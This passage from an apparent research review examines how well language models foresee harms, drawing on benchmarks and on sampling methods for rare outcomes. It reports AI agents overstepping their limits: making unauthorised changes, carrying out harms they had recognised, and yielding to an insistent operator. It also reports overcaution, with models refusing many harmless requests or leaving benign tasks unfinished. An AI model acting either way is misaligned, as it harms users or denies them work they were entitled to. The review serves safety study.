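- In the execution test, it takes over just before the risky action and decides what to do. Another model scores its choice from 0 to 3 for the likelihood and severity of harm, and only a 3, meaning completely safe, counts as a pass.

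| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| Average of all nine models | 99.3% | 78.2% | 13.3% |

The knowledge scores probably overstate what the models knew. All 328 cases are risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score on both the knowledge and identification tests. The general descriptions also nearly contain the answer, since "deleted the files without verifying their importance" already identifies what went wrong. In the full record, the model has to find that detail among many others. The execution scores don't show how often agents behave dangerously in general, because the researchers chose situations where agents had already gone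 wrong.

As a remedy, Tang and colleagues had one copy of the model rewrite the record and the proposed action as a general description before the action ran. Another copy judged that description and sent its objections back to the agent. Across eight models, the average execution score was 14% without help, 45% with safety instructions in the prompt, and 69% with this check. The agents' helpfulness ratings were about the same with the check as with the instructions. In one case, an agent was about to share financial data. The checker objected to the range of dates when given the full record, but to sending sensitive information without the user's consent when given the general description.

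The researchers fully compared checking with and without the restatement only for GPT-4o-mini, and the restatement helped. A consequence simulator could easily use the same step. But restating can remove the clue that matters. For example, a summary that mentions only that the user is considering a loan to a relative would leave out the brother's court cases.

### False alarms and missing facts

Newer tests include harmless cases to distinguish models that notice a danger from models that habitually call actions risky. In *SEAM* (2026), Zhou, Xiong and colleagues wrote 600 computer tasks in which no single page reveals the danger. In one task, a colleague asks the assistant to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. In the harmless version of the task, the water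 is 32 °C.

The researchers showed models all the pages of a task and asked whether to proceed. With reasoning on, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. Without reasoning, they distinguished the two much less well, answering "stop" for 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks and 38% to 44% of the harmless ones. This is encouraging for a consequence simulator that reasons before it answers. But where harm is uncommon, false alarms could still outnumber correct ones. If 2% of bookings were dangerous, and a model caught 95% of those while wrongly stopping 12% of the rest, about six of every seven alarms would be false.

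Agents did much worse when they had to look for the relevant fact. In some versions of the tasks, the note about the person was in a separate email that the agent had no need to open. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning, opened it in 6% of runs and went ahead with the harmful action in 93%. In the nine runs where it opened the email, it stopped in eight. A consequence simulator that works only from the user's account can also miss relevant facts, so it may need to ask questions before forecasting.

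Models also raise alarms for the wrong reason. *PASTABench* (2026) tests whether a model monitoring a task interrupts at the right time and names the right risk. Even the best models failed to identify the correct risk in about a third of the cases that called for an interruption. The hardest category was gaps in safety procedures, where models interrupted effectively between 0% and 33% of the time. A forecast that warns of the wrong harm might still lead to the safer choice, but it could also lead the user to take the wrong precautions.

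*AURA-Eval* (2026) grades models' reasoning about risk, from showing no awareness of a risk to projecting its consequences. In scenarios where the agent could not finish the task safely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 reached the top grade in 58% to 67% of cases. About 20% of leading models' outputs showed no awareness of the risk. Unsafe behavior fell most sharply between outputs that only noticed a risk and outputs that explicitly assessed it, although some models projected the consequences and still went ahead.

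### Going ahead with a recognized harm

Zhou and colleagues measured how often models acting as agents carry out harms that they recognize when asked. The models that answered "stop" to nearly all the harmful tasks carried out 18% to 51% of the harms when they acted as agents on the same pages. In 81% to 89% of the cases where an agent carried out the harm, the same model had answered "stop" when asked. One agent wrote that an MRI scan would be dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the booking.

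The warning's location made a large difference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning carried out 52% of the harms when it had to combine the facts itself. It carried out 18% when the colleague's email stated the danger in one sentence, and 2% when the user's instruction contained that sentence. A simulator's warning to an agent should therefore go in the instructions rather than among the other documents the agent will read.

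The proprietary models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, carried out at most 3.6% of the harms. They also completed fewer of the harmless tasks, between 24% and 84%, compared with at least 92% for the other general-purpose models. GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort had the best balance, carrying out 3.6% of the harms and completing 84% of the harmless tasks.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found a similar gap in robot control. Each of its eleven tasks pairs an ordinary instruction with a hidden hazard, such as a request to mix two stock bottles that contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Six models chose the unsafe action 14% of the time when a chat question described the scene and asked what a robot should do, but 47% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot arm. Three open-weight models accounted for the whole increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and two GPT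 models showed no measurable change.

Models may take some of these unsafe actions because they don't notice the hazard. When models chose the unsafe action in a single-turn answer, they had flagged the hazard first 90% of the time. In tasks where they acted step by step, that fell to 55%, and in 32% of unsafe episodes they never mentioned the hazard. The difference is hard to interpret because the models show different amounts of their reasoning.

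Alt also had a simulated operator insist whenever a model declined. Acting step by step, Claude Fable 5.2 took the dangerous action on the original instruction alone in only 2 of 220 episodes, but it gave in to the operator in 54 more, even though the operator's messages contained no new information about the hazard. The GPT models never gave in, but they left 19% to 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished.

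Chatbots that only give advice can show the same gap. *GrandGuard* (2026) covers requests that could be dangerous for older adults. When asked directly, most models rated at least 60% of the requests as unsafe, but their share of safe replies ranged from 23% to 90%. In the worst case, a model's share of safe replies was about 50 percentage points lower than the share of requests it flagged. Claude Sonnet models instead gave safe replies to more requests than they flagged. For most models, asking about the risk separately should therefore reveal more than trying to infer it from their advice.

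### Predicting risk several actions ahead

In the spa example, the harm follows from the next click, but many side effects appear later, after further actions that the model also has to predict. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven prediction models on recorded runs of office work with software tools and of household tasks. Each model read the record up to some point, along with the next proposed action, and predicted whether a particular action would break a safety rule. That action was either the proposed one or one of the next five in the office environment, and either the proposed one or one of the next two in the household environment.

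The researchers scored accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right, separately from risk recall, the share of risky cases that the model flagged. If 20 of 1,000 cases are risky, a model that never flags anything has 98% accuracy but 0% risk recall.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Risky cases | 0 | 20 |
| Safe cases | 0 | 980 |

accuracy = (0 + 980) / 1,000 = 98%

risk recall = 0 / 20 = 0%

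The model is right 98% of the time but misses every harm. The next table compares it with two other invented predictors. Each user takes an action unless the predictor flags it. The action gains 1 unit in a safe case and loses a large amount in a risky one. If the predictor flags the action, the user chooses an alternative that always gains 0.5 units. The last two columns show how much less each user gains in total than they would with perfect foresight.

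| Predictor | Accuracy | Risk recall | Shortfall if the harm costs 1,000 | Shortfall if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 98% | 0% | 20,010 | 210 |
| Flags 15 risky and 40 safe cases | 95.5% | 75% | 5,022.5 | 72.5 |
| Flags everything | 2% | 100% | 490 | 490 |

When the harm is a loss of 1,000 units, following the most accurate predictor gives the worst result and following the least accurate gives the best. When the loss is 10 units, the selective predictor is best, and flagging everything is worse than flagging nothing. Recall therefore reveals missed harms that accuracy can hide, but choosing the best predictor also requires knowing how many false alarms each one raises and what the stakes are.

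Zhao and colleagues found the same mismatch in real predictions. Models often had high accuracy but weak recall, especially in the household environment when they had only general safety guidance or rules that the researchers had extracted from other tasks. Advice about private life usually has to rely on general guidance too. Several models' recall dropped after the first action while their accuracy stayed fairly stable. But recall sometimes recovered at later actions in the household environment, and Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict how environments respond, kept its recall comparatively steady when it judged the later action directly.

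Instead of judging directly, a model could write out the intervening steps one at a time, much as a consequence simulator writes a rollout. When Qwen3.5-27B did this in the office environment with the full rules available, it had higher accuracy at the sixth action but lower recall than when it judged directly. This is only one model in one environment, but we would expect this result if rollouts tend to follow the most ordinary course of events.

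A model can have low recall on distant actions even when it foresees the harm, because each prediction had to be a yes or no about one exact action. If it predicts that private data will leak at the fourth action and the leak comes at the third, it scores one false alarm and one miss. Yes-or-no answers also hide any risk below 50%, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would miss every violation it gave a 10% chance.

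Training models to foresee consequences seems to help. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast where an agent's actions would lead before judging their safety. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests planning risks in long computer tasks, unsafe behavior got through 7.5% of the time with this model and 21.1% of the time with a version that skipped the forecasting. The rate was 5.3% when the model saw what actually happened next.

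### What happens to a prediction after it is made

Zhao and colleagues also let predictions influence agents as they worked. In an advisory version, the agent could consult predictions but was free to ignore them. Four agents' safety scores on the office tasks changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 points out of 100, compared with having no predictions. In an enforced version, a guard blocked any action it rated as too risky, and all four scores rose, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Task completion changed by between −8.4 and +0.1 points, and the agents processed about six times as much text. On the household tasks, neither version helped consistently.

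The researchers then altered the content of the predictions to see whether it mattered. These are the scores for Qwen3.5-27B on the office tasks.

| What the guard used | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal verdicts, with unrelated text as the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results of trying the action in a copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

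Reversing the predictions, so that safe actions looked risky and risky ones safe, produced the highest safety score. Most actions are safe, so the reversed guard probably blocked nearly everything, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the reversed predictions gave a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. A high safety score alone is therefore not evidence that a model foresees harm, and a reward that counted only avoided harm would also favor inaction.

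Zhao and colleagues conclude from the test with unrelated explanations that safety gains don't depend on faithful use of the prediction. That goes a little too far, because the guard in that test still received the original verdict on whether the action was risky. The result is better evidence that the explanations helped agents finish their tasks. More surprisingly, trying each action in a copy of the environment protected the agent no better than predicting the result (last row of the table). This suggests that many of the remaining violations were not visible in the immediate effect of a single action.

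In the researchers' case studies, some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to act. One agent drafted a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The forecast included no violation, so the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. A forecast that omits a harm can therefore be worse than no forecast if the agent would otherwise have checked for itself.

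In another case, an agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked this and recommended switching the strip off, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor detected the hazard and put the risk at 0.45. The guard blocked only risks above 0.7, so it allowed the action, which then failed the safety check. If the score is a probability, this fixed threshold would also allow action A from the earlier example, even with a correct forecast, because A has only a 0.2% chance of a large loss.

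### Unauthorized changes

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects in ordinary office work. Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model made changes that the user had not authorized. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. In 7.6% of all runs, people outside the organization could see the unauthorized changes.

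In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails fit that description. In another, the user asks for a reply to a customer, and the agent also comments on a related internal ticket. Models made unauthorized changes in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests, compared with 8.4% of other runs. The models had instructions to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous.

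These figures describe what the models did more than what they foresaw. No one asked the models what would happen, so an agent that foresaw a problem and carried on scores the same as one that never thought of it. The benchmark also measures whether the agent had permission to act rather than whether the action caused harm. Forwarding one of Alice's two emails without asking counts as a violation even if it was the one the user meant, while an authorized change with disastrous results would not count. A model could therefore score very well by following instructions narrowly, without predicting anything.

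### How rare and how severe the tested harms are

Almost none of the harms in these studies are rare outcomes of the action. All 328 of Tang and colleagues' cases are risky. In *SEAM* and *SayDo*, the danger follows from the facts on the screen or in the scene. For example, the hot tub is at 40 °C every time, and bleach always reacts with the acid. The model has to put these facts together, but it doesn't have to judge how likely the harm is. Alt states that *SayDo* leaves out uncertain hazards. Most actions are safe in the environments that Zhao and colleagues used, but the predictors only had to answer yes or no. None of these studies tests whether a model that identifies a harm gives it an accurate probability.

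The harms range from an email sent to the wrong person to chlorine gas in a laboratory or an MRI scan for someone with a pacemaker, either of which could kill. They typically affect one person or the few people nearby. The scores seldom distinguish between degrees of severity. ToolEmu's scale combines severity and likelihood into one number, so a likely nuisance and an unlikely disaster can get the same score. Kovalenko and Redchych use a simpler scheme that separates changes someone can correct later from those nobody can undo. Their irreversible group includes canceling an order and sending an email, and would also include wiping a hospital's records.

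It is unclear whether models would foresee catastrophic harms more or less easily than mundane ones. Notorious dangers such as mixing bleach and acid appear in many safety guides, so a model may identify them more readily. But a catastrophe that begins with an ordinary action usually takes many steps, and recall tended to be lower for harms that took many steps. The catastrophe may also not resemble anything in the guides, and *PASTABench* found the weakest performance on hazards outside the well-represented categories.

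*SEAM*'s 600 tasks come from 150 distinct combinations of a person and a hazard, so even a model that noticed the danger in all 150 could still miss up to about 2% of similar harms. This follows from the same calculation that required 1,500 cases to be reasonably sure of seeing a one-in-500 loss. The 150 dangers are also certain, and a model that noticed them all could still overlook uncertain ones. When a check reports no risk, the model may have considered a catastrophe and estimated its probability at 0.2%, or it may never have considered it.

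## Prompting and sampling for unlikely severe outcomes

The most obvious way to find a rare harm is to run the simulator more times. If a simulator produces the loss in action A at its true rate of 0.2%, ten rollouts include it about 2% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 1,500 rollouts, the same number of real cases a test would need. A simulator that underestimates the probability of the loss needs many more.

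| How often the simulator produces the loss | Chance of seeing it in 10 rollouts | In 100 | In 1,500 | Rollouts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 95% | about 1,500 |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 26% | about 15,000 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

A developer who only wants to know whether the harm is possible can stop at the first loss. Estimating a 0.2% loss rate to within about 20%, 95% of the time, takes roughly 50,000 rollouts, which would contain about 100 losses. With only 1,500 rollouts, each additional loss lowers the estimated value of action A by about 0.67 units, which is more than the value of action B.

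### Rollouts that don't follow the odds

These figures depend on each rollout being a fair draw from the probabilities the simulator would state. But language models often don't sample in proportion to the odds, even when the prompt states them. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2025) examined the probabilities that models assign to the next word after a text about, for example, a weighted coin, and found that they did not match the odds in the text. GPT-4o-mini often favored the option mentioned first and Llama-3.1-8B the one mentioned second, regardless of which was more likely.

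Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose among five options with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. In 200 separate calls, it gave the same option virtually every time. Over five similar tasks, the model put an average of 52% of the probability on the wrong options when it drew one answer per call, but only 3% when it described the whole distribution in a single call. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, would not fix this. Some of the model's preferences were so strong that recovering a 70:30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the maximum allowed is 2.

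Rollouts can leave out a rare loss that the model knows about, but they can also produce it far too often. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, more than a hundred times too high. Training designed to correct such errors reduced this to 4.1%, still about eight times too high.

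Post-training seems to be part of the cause. In the OLMo-2 family, Jang and colleagues found that the sampling error grew at every post-training stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 in the final one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters still gave higher helpfulness scores to the more typical text, meaning text that a base model considers more probable. If training rewards typicality, then among answers of equal quality

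new probability ∝ (base model's probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α / β

where α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and β is the strength of the KL penalty, a training cost for moving away from the starting model. Suppose α and β are equal, so γ is 2. A rollout type with a 0.2% probability in the base model then falls to about one in 250,000, and seeing it would take about 750,000 rollouts instead of 1,500.

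GPT-4o and the small Qwen model are much less capable than the best current models, and choosing a letter or flipping a coin is a narrower task than describing the consequences of a loan. A long rollout also has many points where events could diverge. But rollouts with different wording can still describe the same events. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model wrote three stories from the same opening words. The details varied, but in all three a woman named Elara vanished and her side of the bed was cold.

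A developer can avoid biased draws by asking the simulator for a list of outcomes with probabilities and having an ordinary program pick one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The simulator then writes the rollout that leads to that outcome. A language model can't be relied on to make the random pick itself. For example, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls when Jang and colleagues asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100. Using a program makes the frequencies in the rollouts match the stated probabilities, but it can't add a harm that is missing from the list.

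### Asking for several outcomes with probabilities

Verbalized sampling is one way to get such a list. Zhang and colleagues prompt the model for five possible responses, each with a numerical probability. In one version, they tell it to sample from the tails, so that every response has a probability below 10%. For the loan, a developer might ask for twenty things that could happen within three years, each with a probability below 1%.

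The method widens the range of answers. In creative writing, it made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those produced by asking for one at a time, and lowering the probability limit in the prompt increased diversity further. On 40 questions with many valid answers, such as naming a US state, it produced more of the valid answers than the other prompts did, and almost all its answers were correct.

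Much of this benefit may come from asking for a list. When people rated the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, single requests scored 1.83, an ordinary list 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities, while a small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

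The probabilities call for more caution than the list of outcomes. When Zhang and colleagues averaged ten sets of probabilities for US states, the result closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. They wanted this match because they were trying to recover the variety of the base model. In a forecast, the same match could be a serious flaw, because probabilities that follow the text would overstate familiar harms such as lawsuits and understate those that people seldom write about. None of these tests asked for harms, so they are evidence only about variety in general. A sensible way to use the method is to collect the outcomes first and estimate their probabilities separately.

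### Assuming that the plan has failed

A model asked directly for the worst plausible outcomes has to judge which outcomes are plausible, and it may list only familiar ones. A premortem removes that judgment because the model is told that the plan has already failed and is asked to explain why. If the plan is to lend money to a relative, for example, the model is told that it is 2029 and the loan has split the family, and it has to describe how that happened.

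For the same reason, a premortem produces a disaster story about any action, however safe. The harm in the story may belong on the list of harms, but getting such a story is not evidence that the harm is likely.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts, including a premortem, on 100 yes-or-no questions with four models from 2024. The premortem improved the Brier score by 0.008 compared with a plain request, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the other prompts also made little difference. Prompts that started from how often similar events had happened looked slightly better in one of the two planned analyses but not in the main one. The questions already named the events, so the study tested whether a premortem made stated probabilities more accurate but not whether it would bring up harms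 that nobody had named.

In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) test a prompting method they call premortem reasoning. The prompt has the model list ways its reply could cause harm, explain the consequences of each, set limits to prevent them, and only then answer. On requests for unethical help in finance, law and medicine, the method reduced the average harmfulness of replies from 3.22 to 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 5, where lower is safer. A prompt that simply told models to be safe reached 2.62, so listing specific harms seems to help more than a general warning.

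But this measures the safety of the replies, not the quality of the lists, and a model that refused every request would also do very well. When the researchers trained a model with the same structure, using examples and then reinforcement learning, it wrongly refused 36% of harmless requests. Adding a penalty for needless refusals lowered that only to 32%. The researchers also compared two versions of another model trained only on examples, one taught to list harms first and the other to list positive goals first. Both refused 98% of the harmless requests, so the comparison can't show which kind of list is better for finding harms.

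More lines of reasoning about harm made replies safer only up to a point. In tests with 1 to 11 lines, Qwen2.5-32B gave its safest replies with two to five and slightly less safe ones with more. Qwen2.5-72B did best with five to nine. A developer who wants a longer list may get better results by combining several short lists from separate calls.

### Whether naming a harm inflates its probability

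A common objection to these prompts is that a vivid description makes a harm seem more likely than it is. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, explains how this can happen in people. In their account, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of a description H compared with its alternative is

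P(H) = support for H / (support for H + support for the alternative)

Suppose "the loan goes well" has a support of 97 and "the loan goes badly" has a support of 3, so the judged chance of a bad result is 3%. A more detailed description of the bad result is "the brother defaults, or he sues, or the lender's marriage breaks down, or something else goes wrong". If those four parts have supports of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the total is 5 and the judged chance rises to 4.9%, though the two descriptions cover the same events.

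The theory predicts the increase, but the higher figure could still be the more accurate one, because the estimate from the short description may have left out the marriage. Listing the parts corrected an error if the true chance is 5%, but introduced one if it is 3%. Finding out which is more common for a given simulator requires comparing its forecasts with actual outcomes.

In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, a premortem prompt, which has the model imagine outcomes in detail, raised the average forecast only slightly, from 45.3% with the plain prompt to 46.9%. A one-sided prompt could have a larger effect, since the premortem instructions in their follow-up study had the model imagine both that the event had happened and that it had not. An increase of 1.6 percentage points could also be large for an unlikely outcome, because it would make a 0.2% risk nine times as high.

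Such an overestimate can steer users away from a good action, though it wouldn't change the choice between A and B. To limit the overestimate, a developer can describe the good outcomes in as much detail as the bad ones, then ask for the probabilities of all the outcomes together in a new query that omits the story. Andrews and Sarkar's result supports this, since asking about all the related events at once nearly eliminated the inconsistency in their model's forecasts.

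### Breaking a harm into conditional steps

Models can find it easier to give a sensible figure for each step toward a harm than for the harm itself. If a lawsuit can come only from a dispute, and a dispute only from a default, then

P(lawsuit) = P(default) × P(dispute given default) × P(lawsuit given dispute)

Each of these probabilities can be an ordinary percentage even when their product is very small. In the next table, the figures are invented, and the lawsuit is the 1,000-unit loss in action A.

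| | Default | Dispute | Lawsuit | Product | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 20% | 20% | 0.2% | B |
| Every step half as likely | 2.5% | 10% | 10% | 0.025% | A (wrong) |
| Every step twice as likely | 10% | 40% | 40% | 1.6% | B |
| Dispute estimated without the condition | 5% | 1% | 20% | 0.01% | A (wrong) |

Halving each of the three probabilities makes the result one-eighth of what it should be, which is enough to change the decision. The mistake in the last row is easier to overlook. Only 1% of all loans lead to a dispute, compared with 20% of loans already in default, so a simulator that gives the 1% figure at this step counts the rarity of default twice. A chain also covers only one route to the harm. If the brother might sue over an inheritance after the loan sours their relationship, the developer has to estimate that route separately and add it, counting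 any overlap once.

Breaking events down made no significant difference to accuracy in Schoenegger and colleagues' first study. Their second study tested a prompt, written by expert human forecasters, that asked for the odds of an event, then the odds given two or three related statements, and finally an overall figure. This prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023 and was the only one of 18 to have a significant effect. The models dated from 2024, and few if any of the questions concerned events as rare as one in 500, where breaking the event down should help most. But language models have also done poorly on conditional questions in other tests. Breaking a forecast into steps may be more useful for finding where it went wrong than for producing its final number.

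### Checklists from engineering

Engineers use systematic methods as well as imagination to find hazards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a process one part at a time and applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse". In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists the ways each component can fail and rates each failure's severity, frequency and detectability. Applying the HAZOP guide words to the loan repayments could produce these questions.

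- No: what if the brother never repays anything?
- More: what if he needs a second loan to save the first?
- Late: what if repayment comes after the lender's own mortgage is due?
- Reverse: what if he claims that the lender owes him money?

A checklist can bring up harms that seldom appear in text about loans, because its questions come from the structure of the plan. But the guide words apply only to parts of the plan that someone has written down, so the checklist won't cover the lender's marriage if the user never mentions it.

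*SIMMER* (2026) tested a related idea by adding structured checks to the prompt, so that GPT-5.4 considered possible failures before writing its plan. Across 100 tasks, failures fell by an average of 1.48 per plan. Irreversible failures fell from 0.55 to about 0.37 per plan, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.35 for the reduction. This is good evidence that checking first prevents some mistakes, but weaker evidence that it prevents irreversible ones. The failure counts also don't measure how often the checks raised a false alarm.

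False alarms matter because a checklist generates many possible harms, and small overestimates of their probabilities can add up to a large error. None of the experiments on these prompts compared them fairly. A fair comparison would use past decisions with known results, including many that turned out well. It would count how many of the actual harms each prompt raised and how many of the harms it raised never happened, and it would record the probabilities the simulator gave to both.

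### Steering rollouts toward a known harm

Once someone has named a harm, statistical methods can estimate its frequency in a simulator's output without tens of thousands of ordinary rollouts. The methods need a program or another model that can recognize the harm in a finished text.

Importance sampling draws rollouts from an altered version of the simulator that produces the harm much more often, then corrects for the alteration. Each rollout x gets the weight

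weight(x) = probability of x in the original simulator / probability of x in the altered one

Suppose action A has only two possible rollouts, one with the loss and one without, and the altered version produces each with equal probability.

| Rollout | Original | Altered | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2% | 50% | 0.004 |
| No loss | 99.8% | 50% | 1.996 |

If 50 of 100 altered rollouts contain the loss, its estimated rate is 50 × 0.004 / 100, or 0.2%. If 60 contain it by chance, the estimate is 0.24%. These 100 rollouts estimate the rate about as precisely as 50,000 ordinary ones would. Applying the same weights to the values gives 0.5 × 0.004 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1.996 × 1 = −1.002, the correct value of A.

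Real simulators can write an enormous number of different texts, and steering them well is hard. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the approach on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, looking for stories that were unusually difficult to read. Their program repeatedly cut a story at some point, had the model write a new continuation, and accepted or rejected the change under a rule that favored difficult text. It then combined samples generated at several steering strengths. They describe this as a starting point, since applying it to the largest models would take much more work.

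An altered simulator can also miss some outcomes entirely. If it produces lawsuits but never the breakdown of a marriage, no weighting can recover the missing breakdowns. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) adapts the weighted-ensemble method from physics, which avoids this problem by drawing every word from the original model. The method spends more computation on unfinished texts that seem to be heading toward the harm.

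1. The program starts a fixed number of texts, each with an equal share of the total weight, and lets the model extend them.
2. At set points, it sorts the unfinished texts into groups by how close they seem to the harm.
3. It copies texts in the small groups and discards some in the large ones, so that every group ends up with about the same number. Each group keeps its total weight, which its texts now share equally.
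4. When the texts are complete, it adds up the weights of those that contain the harm.

Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished rollouts mention a missed payment. Each rollout has a weight of 0.01, so these two have a total weight of 0.02. The program copies the two until there are 50, each with a weight of 0.0004, and reduces the other 98 to 50. If 5 of the 50 copies end in a lawsuit and none of the others do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

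Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the program sorts the texts, but the sorting affects its precision. They tested the method on toxic endings to a children's story, which a small model wrote about 1.24 times in 100,000. The best version sorted early text by the model's internal activations and later text by a toxicity score, and was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Sorting by the toxicity score alone made the method less than half as efficient, and sorting at random gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Even the best version's estimates varied between runs by more than the rate being estimated.

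In a second test, with the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers estimated how often the model would comply with harmful requests. For one category, the model complied in 0.25% of 10,000 ordinary samples. The best version of the method gave an average estimate of 0.31% with 1,024 samples per run. These rates are close to the 0.2% loss in action A, so the method is promising for harms in that range. But it requires access to the model's activations, which developers who use a commercial model through its interface usually lack.

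Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, looked at how estimators fail for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some importance-sampling methods often found no example and returned exactly zero, while a method that recombined parts of the model's activations tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu therefore proposed a family of scores that stay finite at zero and can penalize underestimates more heavily. One older member of the family, which does become infinite at zero, is

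ln(estimate / true rate) + true rate / estimate − 1

This gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, whereas the Brier score penalizes the high estimate far more than the low one. Calculating the penalty requires the true rate. Researchers can find that rate for a small model by sampling on a huge scale, but they can't find the true rate of lawsuits this way because they can't repeat real events.

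### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how risk grows when a model answers many different queries. A developer may be able to test 1,000 queries before releasing a model that will answer millions. For each test query, the researchers measure the probability that the model produces a certain harmful output, even if it never appears in an ordinary sample. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and fit the line

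−ln(−ln p) = a × ln(n) + b

where p is the probability exceeded by one query in n. The line then gives a forecast for larger n. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in the number of queries cuts the power of ten in the probability by a third.

| Number of queries | Probability for the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% | measured |
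| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method, so they overestimated the risk more often than they underestimated it.

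A factor of ten is enough to reverse the choice between A and B, so these forecasts are better for deciding where to look for severe outcomes than for calculating an expected value. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones. If a simulator is tested on loans between relatives and users then ask about medicines, the risks could be entirely different.

### The model's rate and the real rate

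All of these methods estimate how often a language model writes something. This is what matters when the harm is the output itself, such as instructions for making a poison. A consequence simulator instead describes harms that happen in the world, and it may describe them more or less often than they occur. If lawsuits follow 0.2% of loans but appear in 0.02% of rollouts, even a perfect estimator will return 0.02%, and the user will choose action A, just as they would have after 50,000 ordinary rollouts.

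Prompts for finding harms can get a model to name a risk it had left out, but the same model still estimates the probability. Correcting that estimate takes outside evidence, such as court records or default rates for similar loans. How to combine the harms and their probabilities into a single score is a separate decision.

Estimating how often an outcome appears in the simulator's rollouts is still useful, because that rate can be compared with the probability it gives when asked. Suppose it gives a lawsuit a 0.2% chance, but an estimated 0.001% of its rollouts include one. A developer who averages the reward over 100 rollouts will almost certainly get a result that omits the lawsuit, even though asking the simulator directly would have revealed the risk.

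## Why missed harms grow when the simulator's verdict is the reward

An omitted harm does more damage when forecasts are used to select or reward actions than when someone only reads them. Suppose a simulator omits the harm from its forecasts for 1% of dangerous plans. A user who asks about one dangerous plan has a 1% chance of getting a forecast that omits the harm. A developer who has the simulator score hundreds of dangerous plans and keeps the highest-scoring one will probably choose a plan whose harm was omitted, because the omission raised its score. Training a model on the scores has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring advice more common.

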